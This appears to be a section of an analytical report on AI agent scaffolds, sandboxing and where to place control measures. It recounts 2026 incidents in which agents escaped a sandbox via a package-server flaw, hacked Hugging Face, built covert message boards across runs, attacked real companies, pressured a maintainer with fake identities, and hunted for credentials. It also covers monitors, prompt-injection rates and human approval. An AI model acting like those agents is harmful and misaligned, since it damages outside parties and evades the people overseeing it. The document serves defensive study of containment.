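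That last drop is partly an artifact. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split them up, it usually left out the answer options. The model then had to answer each part as an open-ended question, and a final model call turned those answers into a choice. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

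A smaller experiment tested the effects of format and scaffold separately. Five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a scaffold that sent the whole question to three model calls and combined their answers. On the three safety tests included, the open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Adding the scaffold made almost no difference within either format. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold, and in open-ended form they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The format effect is partly due to scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

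Scaffolds can affect conduct even when the format is fixed. The scaffold with a critic kept the answer options, and its average effect was under 1 point, but it changed the bias results a lot. On questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the passage left the answer open, it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic's instructions apparently made the models too ready to reply that they couldn't tell. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions. Neutral instructions moved bias scores by less than 4 points, while strict instructions to look for bias lowered them by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model.

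These results are only indirect evidence about agents with a shell. The ReAct loop had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search tool limited to the prompt, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. No model could delete a file, send a message or run a program, so the experiment couldn't measure whether a scaffold makes harmful actions more likely. It also didn't test deception, hacking or help with weapons. In a study Gringras cites, Yin and colleagues used 750 tasks for agents in physical settings and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

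Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous abilities, but according to Gringras they still measure traits such as bias and sycophancy by asking the model directly. Evaluators should instead test an agent that will have a shell by giving it realistic work in the scaffold its users will have, with the same permissions and approval steps, and recording what it does. They would need to repeat the test after any substantial change to the scaffold, even if the model stayed the same.

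## Containing an agent that has a shell

A realistic test gives the agent the same access its users will give it, which for most coding agents includes a shell. The testers then have to keep the agent's commands from doing damage outside the test. If an agent has only a few narrow tools, a designer can check what each one does, but a shell can run too many different commands to check one by one. What the agent can affect is then limited by what its machine can reach.

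### From a list of tools to a map of connections

Suppose a customer service agent has three tools. One looks up an order, one reads the returns policy, and one replies to the customer who wrote in. The designer can work out most of what could go wrong. The agent might look up the wrong order, or tell one customer about another's purchases. But it can't delete an order, however capable the model is, because none of the tools deletes anything.

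A short list of tools can understate what an agent can do if the tools affect each other. Suppose a coding agent can only edit files in one folder and run the project's tests. Tests are programs, so the agent can write any program into a test file and run it, which gives it nearly the reach of a shell. Containment depends on whether the agent can get new code to run, which most useful coding agents can do.

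For those agents, listing what the machine can reach is more practical than listing what the agent can do. The designer starts with the files the agent's account can open and the addresses the machine can contact, adds whatever those can reach, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. For example, a password in a file may open an account on another machine, and a server that fetches web pages on request connects the agent to the web. The result is the agent's real boundary, which can be much larger than the sandbox. It can also grow without any change to the sandbox, if a colleague changes the settings on a server that the sandbox uses.

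### An offline sandbox with a package server

Suppose a company runs coding agents in containers, each with a shell and no direct internet connection. The agents' programs need software libraries, so the firewall allows connections to one internal package server, which downloads libraries from public registries and keeps copies. Every container logs in to this server with the same password. The sandbox's real boundary therefore includes a server that connects to the internet and is shared by every container, though the company would probably describe the sandbox as offline.

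| Inside the boundary | Why | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords saved among the project's files | The agent's account can read them | Deleting them before the run |
| The core of the host's operating system | All containers on a machine share it | A separate virtual machine for each agent |
| Files on the package server | The shared password gives access to them | A read-only account that sees only approved packages |
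| Other agents | They can read what one agent leaves on the server | Blocking agents from writing to the server |
| The public internet | The server connects to it | A server with a fixed stock of packages and no outside connection |
| Other machines that install packages from the server | They trust what it supplies | A separate server for agents |

An agent can reach some of these only through a fault. The package server, for example, is supposed to fetch only packages, so an agent can use it to reach the rest of the internet only if the server has a flaw or a careless setting. A designer might reasonably ignore that possibility for a weak model, but for models that can take over AISI's hardest test network, it is safer to assume that a flaw exists and the agent will find it. The designer should therefore work out what the agent could reach by taking control of the package server.

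### OpenAI's package server

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox much like this one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its research environment gave agents a computer with tools such as a shell, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the network separately. Containers got their packages from an internal server. During ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet.

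The models were looking for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They used login details that people had left exposed online and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers behind its dataset service and download four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

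The agents also communicated with each other, although they were working on separate tasks and OpenAI had not given them its tool for collaboration. This had begun in May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. At that stage they didn't need to exploit any flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Two agents could communicate through any place where both can read and write.

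OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The server failed under the agents' traffic on July 4. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Within two days, agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had closed the known routes, but the agents could still reach a complicated server with an outside connection.

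The agents were most likely to misbehave on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This is a problem for evaluators, because allowing more reasoning brings a score closer to a model's true ability but also gives the model more time to probe its sandbox.

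*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the same research model had already escaped sandboxes in other tests, without attacking another company. Anthropic's Mythos had also escaped a sandbox during safety testing and emailed a researcher.

### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. None of the models had needed to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access.

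In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further in. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

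Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review covered runs that might have had an open connection, so this isn't the rate at which models misbehave when they have one. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had overlooked, bringing the total to seven runs. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

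Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that let them continue. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

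In a simulated version of the same test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior on real systems. Still, they suggest that although the open connection let the models reach real companies, what they did there also depended on the model.

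### Internet access allowed on purpose

The *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

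In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said some of the attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant. The behavior began on July 25. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on July 28. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

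AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. But the virtual machines did not protect the people outside, because the agents could contact them over a connection that AISI had permitted.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The gap suggests that the choice of model mattered, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As in the OpenAI case, agents in separate runs had created a way to communicate that nobody had given them.

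Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. But AISI found similar behavior in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so fixing the tasks would probably not have prevented every case.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In October, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts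 web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

The fetch tool shows that a narrow tool's effects can be hard to list, even when it has a single function and built-in limits. A tool that contacts other systems can trigger anything those systems do in response, and the tool's designer doesn't control them.

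In the best-known case, the model used no technical workaround. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it submitted a made-up tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models in the other disclosures, so a model needs only a live connection and a badly chosen task, not advanced hacking skills, to do this kind of harm.

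Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

| Disclosure | Internet access in the tests | How agents reached outside systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked, except for packages through an internal server | Through a flaw in that server | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
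| Anthropic, July | Supposed to be blocked | Through a connection left open by mistake | Agents broke into three organizations' systems |
| AISI, August | Allowed | Through the permitted connection | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |
| Anthropic, October | Allowed in at least some tests | Mostly through permitted connections | Unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact |

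Of the four disclosures, only OpenAI's involved agents breaking out of a sandbox to reach the internet; in the other three, the agents already had internet access.

### Functions missing from the scaffold

During the July evaluation, OpenAI's agents browsed the open internet and sent each other messages, though they had no tool for either. The company found a smaller example in its training records. An agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time.

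These cases support premise 1, that a shell lets a model do whatever a specialized scaffold would let it do. No command can supply a network connection by itself, but the shell let the agents find and use one that OpenAI had overlooked. Removing a tool from the scaffold therefore doesn't stop an agent that can run code from doing what the tool did, as long as the machine can still reach another way to do it. An engineer who had studied only the list of tools would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's agents could do.

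Scaffolds may still affect risk. None of the four disclosures compared scaffolds under controlled conditions, so we can't tell from them whether the same models would have done less damage in a different scaffold. In the July and August cases, the testers had also turned off safeguards that the developers' products normally have. The disclosures are strong evidence that such behavior is possible, but weak evidence about how often it happens in ordinary use.

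OpenAI later ran a rough comparison, using a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's Codex product instead of the lighter, generic prompts used to evaluate research models. This counts against premise 3 because it suggests that the same model can be much less dangerous in one setup than in another. However, the experiment changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so the instructions may account for most of the drop. A proper test of the premise would also have to show that the agent still solved as many tasks.

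Even a hundredfold reduction is not containment. Suppose an agent compromises an outside system in 10% of runs with the generic prompt and in 0.1% with the production scaffold. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 runs with the safer setup is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, so they also need limits that hold when the model behaves badly.

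### Four ways to limit the agent

A designer can withhold the shell, filter the commands, isolate the machine or restrict its network.

| Option | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the shell | The agent can do only what its tools do, provided that the tools have no flaws and can't run new code | The agent fails at tasks the designer didn't foresee |
| Filter commands | Nothing absolute, since it stops only what the filter recognizes | Delays, and some harmless commands blocked |
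| Isolate the machine | Commands can't alter the host or its other programs, unless the isolation has a flaw | More computing and setup, and no direct access to the user's own files and programs |
| Restrict the network | The machine can contact only permitted addresses, though those may lead further | No live web, and no new packages unless someone supplies them |

Withholding the shell gives the clearest guarantee, and it suits jobs like the customer service agent's. For broader work it can hurt performance. In Mak and colleagues' simulated software company, models did much worse with job-specific tools than with a shell. It would also defeat the purpose of most hacking tests, since attackers' agents have a shell.

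A filter lets the agent keep its shell but checks each command before it runs. A simple rule that blocks certain words is easy to defeat, because an agent can put the forbidden steps in a script and run it under an innocent name. A filter can read the script too, but no filter can determine what every possible program will do. Developers therefore use other models as filters, since these can take context into account.

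Anthropic tested several such filters on its recorded incidents. Its new real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Some monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI found that the reviewing model in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These results probably overstate how well Anthropic's real-time monitors work, because Anthropic built them after it had seen the incidents. A filter may do worse on behavior that nobody has recorded yet.

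Isolation doesn't depend on recognizing bad behavior, but its strength varies. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent escape. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says, "Containers don't contain." A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape. In OpenAI's incident, two agents took control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One then tried to reach the internet, but network controls blocked it until it found a way through the package server. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, and Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation.

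Restricting the network is the most direct response to the four disclosures, since all of them involved agents acting on systems outside the test. Anthropic believes that its July incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber tests by default in a sealed sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Testers should verify the seal before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision, and they should confirm that each task has a solution. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear instruction if the seal fails, rather than "You do not have internet access", which would then be false.

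OpenAI removed the package server from the affected environment and added two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. A second layer helps most when the two don't fail for the same reason. If each has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package server, one flaw in that server defeats both, and the chance that both fail could be close to 5%. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that its sandboxes can reach.

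AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It still wants realistic tests. Real attackers can look up a flaw or download a program, so an agent in a sealed sandbox may score lower than it would with an attacker using it. Testers can partly reduce this difference by installing common tools and saving copies of useful web pages in advance, but they can't foresee everything a capable agent might look for.

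The new controls also slowed work. OpenAI said it introduced its first ones "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

How much ordinary users lose by keeping an agent offline depends on the job. An agent that repairs existing code can often work offline once someone has installed the right packages, but an agent that books travel can't. If an agent needs the internet, a short list of permitted websites is safer than an open connection, although each site on the list may give the agent a way to reach others.

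Isolation and network limits also don't stop an agent from damaging the things it needs for its work. A sealed sandbox that contains the only copy of a customer database prevents the agent from sending the data to a stranger, but not from deleting it. To prevent that loss, the designer has to give the agent a copy, restrict what its account can change, or keep a backup the agent can't reach.

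## Where control measures should sit

A designer can limit an agent through the model's training, checks by the company that hosts the model, the scaffold, the sandbox, the network, the agent's passwords and keys, or the systems it acts on. If the scaffold made no difference to risk, the designer could leave it without controls. Whether that is safe depends mostly on who chooses the scaffold.

### Seven places for a control measure

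One way to test a measure is to replace the scaffold with a plain loop, keep the model, machine and accounts the same, and check whether the measure still works. The table applies this test to measures in seven places, starting with the model and working outward.

| Place | Information available there | Who runs it | Who can remove it | Does it survive a change of scaffold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
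| The model's training | The whole conversation | The developer | Anyone who can retrain the model | Mostly, though behavior can shift |
| The provider's classifiers and account checks | Text going to and from the model, across many sessions | The company hosting the model | That company | Yes, if the new scaffold uses the same provider |
| The scaffold's permission rules | The user's request, each proposed action and some local details | Whoever sets up the scaffold | That person, and sometimes the user or the agent | No |
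| The operating system | Programs, files and accounts on the machine | The machine's administrator | Anyone with administrator rights | Yes, if the scaffold didn't set it up |
| The network | Addresses contacted and amounts of data sent | The network's operator | The operator | Yes, if it is enforced outside the scaffold |
| The agent's credentials | Which account is making a request, and what it may do | Whoever issues them | The issuer | Yes |
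| The outside systems | The requests that reach them | Their owners | Their owners | Yes |

A model keeps its training in any setup, but the effects of that training can vary with the setup, as Booz Allen found with refusals to attack. Training can also cause harmful behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model it was made from and several public Claude models misbehaved less. In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its real models.

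A provider's classifiers work with any scaffold that calls the hosted model. The provider can also compare an account's sessions and ban the account. But it often can't tell who owns the machine an agent is attacking. An authorized penetration tester and an intruder may send identical commands, so Anthropic handles some requests that could be used for attack or defense through a verification program for defenders, as Guru and colleagues describe.

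Permission rules vary so much between scaffolds that switching scaffolds can remove all of them. In the source code Barbaste and colleagues studied, a scaffold called Hermes blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even after the user turns off its other checks. OpenCode allows almost any command inside the project folder by default. Another scaffold, Pi, runs commands with all the user's permissions. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

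Operating-system isolation passes the test only if someone sets it up outside the scaffold. According to OpenAI, Codex starts its own sandbox, which covers both its built-in file tools and the commands it launches. The agent therefore can't escape the sandbox just by writing a script, but a user who switches to another scaffold runs without that sandbox. Five of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied have no built-in isolation, and in Claude Code the user has to turn it on. An administrator can avoid this problem by giving the agent a restricted account or a virtual machine, which limits whatever scaffold runs there.

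A firewall outside the machine also works with any scaffold, but it has little information for deciding what to block. Encryption usually hides the content of a message, so an upload to a company's private code repository can look the same as an upload to a public one on the same website.

Outside systems can enforce their own rules no matter which agent contacts them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A booking server that rejected early bookings and changes to other customers' places would have prevented both actions.

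### Who can switch off the scaffold's rules

Even if the scaffold stays the same, the user may be able to turn off its rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. For an agent that can write its own programs, those two permissions are nearly equivalent.

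The agent may be able to turn off the rules too. If the rules are in a file its account can change, one shell command can rewrite them. Codex therefore makes a few folders read-only, including the one with its own settings, even inside a project the agent may edit. Hermes reads the setting that disables most of its checks only once, at startup, so malicious instructions can't change it later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions auto mode blocks by default.

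A permission rule is only as secure as the file and account that hold it. A company that relies on such rules should store them where neither the agent nor the employee can edit them.

### Three deployments

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company runs its own agent for its staff. Administrators set requirements that users can't override, including a sandbox for every session. Codex can contact approved addresses freely, can't contact blocked ones, and needs permission for unfamiliar ones. Employees have to log in through the company's workspace, and the machine's secure storage holds their login details.

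The company can enforce these rules because it administers the machines and accounts. An employee might still install another scaffold, which wouldn't follow Codex's settings. To prevent that, the company could restrict which programs run on its machines, or keep the model's API key on a server that accepts requests only from the approved scaffold. It could also set the most important limits in the operating system and the network, where they would apply to both scaffolds.

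An outsider who calls a hosted model from their own scaffold avoids the permission rules in the developer's product, however good they are. The outsider also controls the machine and its network, so only the provider's measures and those of the systems they try to reach still constrain them.

Provider-level checks can be effective. The 832 banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study included users of Anthropic's chat product, its coding agent and its API, so the company could detect misuse through all three. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its July incidents. But a provider can only detect misuse of models it hosts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

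Providers also relax their checks for some outsiders, such as testers who run models with reduced safeguards. The rules Anthropic now asks them to follow can work well when the testers cooperate, but those rules include no technical barrier to mistakes.

In the third case, a person runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. The provider's classifiers and account checks do not apply, because no provider handles the requests. The model's safety training remains at first, but the person can weaken it by retraining the model.

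During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, hosted commercial models refused to analyze the attackers' commands for the company's security team, according to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*. FullStack's *What CISOs can learn from the Hugging Face AI breach* says the team avoided provider refusals by switching to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Attackers can also avoid a provider's refusals by running an open-weight model themselves.

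The table shows which measures bind the user in each case. A measure binds people if they can't remove it themselves.

| Measure | Employee using a company's agent | Outsider using a hosted model in their own scaffold | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes, though imperfectly | Yes, though imperfectly | Only until they retrain the model |
| Provider's checks | Yes, if a provider hosts the model | Yes | No |
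| Scaffold's rules | Yes, if the company locks them | No | No |
| The user's own machine and network | Yes, if the company administers them | No | No |
| Limits on credentials | Yes | Yes, unless they steal broader ones | Yes, unless they steal broader ones |
| Outside systems' rules | Yes | Yes, unless they break in | Yes, unless they break in |

The claim that scaffolds don't matter is partly right about deliberate misuse, because attackers can avoid a scaffold's rules. Against an attacker with an open-weight model, the most dependable protection is in the systems under attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon be about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face, which makes that protection more urgent.

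The same claim is bad advice for a company deploying its own agent, because the company chooses the scaffold and can enforce its rules. An engineer there who considered only the model would give up useful controls.

### What the scaffold can do

The scaffold can compare an action with what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A firewall would not have stopped the command, because it was valid, the server was a permitted address and the agent's account had the right to delete.

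Auto mode is designed to catch this sort of mistake. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted on a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks the facts needed to judge an action. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

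A hosted model's provider also receives the conversation, but the scaffold can add details from the user's machine. Claude Code sends the classifier information on whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic added more of this information after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had kept secret.

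Scaffold-level checks can also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each on several models. When Codex gave GPT-5.6 Sol full access, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded. Codex's automatic reviewer cut that rate by about 70%, to 5.83%. Against the latest Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed and none succeeded in auto mode, so auto mode had almost no room to lower the rate.

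The Codex result is evidence against premise 3, because the same model was much less vulnerable with one scaffold setting than with another. It isn't conclusive, since the report doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol did as much useful work with the reviewer on. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because the attacks were developed against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

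A scaffold can also pause an agent to get the user's approval. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if no user is present.

Finally, a scaffold can keep a record that helps explain what an agent did. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but rarely why. Codex can record the user's request, each approval decision, the results of each tool and any connection that the network rules blocked. When a security alert involves Codex, OpenAI uses another AI agent to read these logs and help staff decide whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

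Such a record is trustworthy only if the agent can't alter it, so the scaffold should send it to another machine. AISI reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor, so records may also become less informative.

### Approval by habit

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is less useful if they approve by habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

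A controlled study by Anthropic is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Human review added very little to the automatic check. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

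These testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. Someone looking after a live customer database would probably be more attentive. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. Even allowing for both, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for ordinary clicking to look like a strong safeguard.

Auto mode does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic earlier tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

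In the same test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would correctly block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent can try another way, but a person who had to review every block would soon learn to expect false alarms.

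The study suggests that asking people less often isn't enough to answer the objection, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Changing what people are asked may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they notice a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

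A sensible approach is to leave routine commands to automatic checks and fixed limits, and to ask a person about plans and steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. It says auto mode is a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

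Automatic approval may also lead people to use agents more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. If the rates of harm in the flagged sessions held for all sessions, total harm would return to its old level once people ran about 2.6 times as many sessions. Auto mode users on business plans submit only about 25% more code changes, which suggests that use has so far grown much less than that.

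### Limited credentials and official guidance

A narrow credential protects a system even when nobody is monitoring the agent. An agent that updates one code repository with a developer's own key can change everything the developer can. If its key instead works only for that repository and expires after an hour, no script or scaffold can use the key on anything else or after the hour is up. If the agent leaves a copy of the key on a shared server, others can use it only until it expires.

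If an agent tries to delete something without permission in one of every 10,000 runs, it will make about ten attempts in 100,000 runs. An automatic check that misses 17% of attempts would let one or two through. An access key that doesn't allow deletion would block them all, unless the agent found another key or a flaw in the server.

Anthropic's log includes an agent that failed to log in to a service and began searching the machine's files and settings for other access tokens. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it. An access token with narrow permissions is therefore much less useful if the machine also holds broader ones or the agent can grant itself new permissions.

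Official guidance also emphasizes limiting access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and says to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Many companies already use agents more widely than this, since coding agents routinely work on valuable private code.

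The guidance illustrates the danger with a fictional purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account.

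The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against keys that never change, keys shared by several agents, and permission checks that run only at startup. A service that checks permissions on every request can block an agent as soon as its access is withdrawn.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to apply these principles. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to give agents identities separate from those of their users. Each action could then be traced to an agent and to the person it was working for. The draft suggests building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use part of an account without having the password. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

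Booth and colleagues ask how to decide the minimum access an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. For an agent with a shell, the designer can base that minimum on the files and services the job requires and let the agent choose its commands.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimum permissions, continuous monitoring and human approval for sensitive or high-impact actions. The study of paid testers suggests that human approval is the least dependable of the three if it relies on frequent prompts.

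NIST's project would mainly help companies that run their own agents. Its first phase covers agents inside an organization and leaves out those from untrusted sources, though later phases may include them. A website or bank that receives requests from a stranger's agent can't rely on the agent to identify itself truthfully or to have a scaffold with adequate safeguards, so it has to enforce limits on its own servers.
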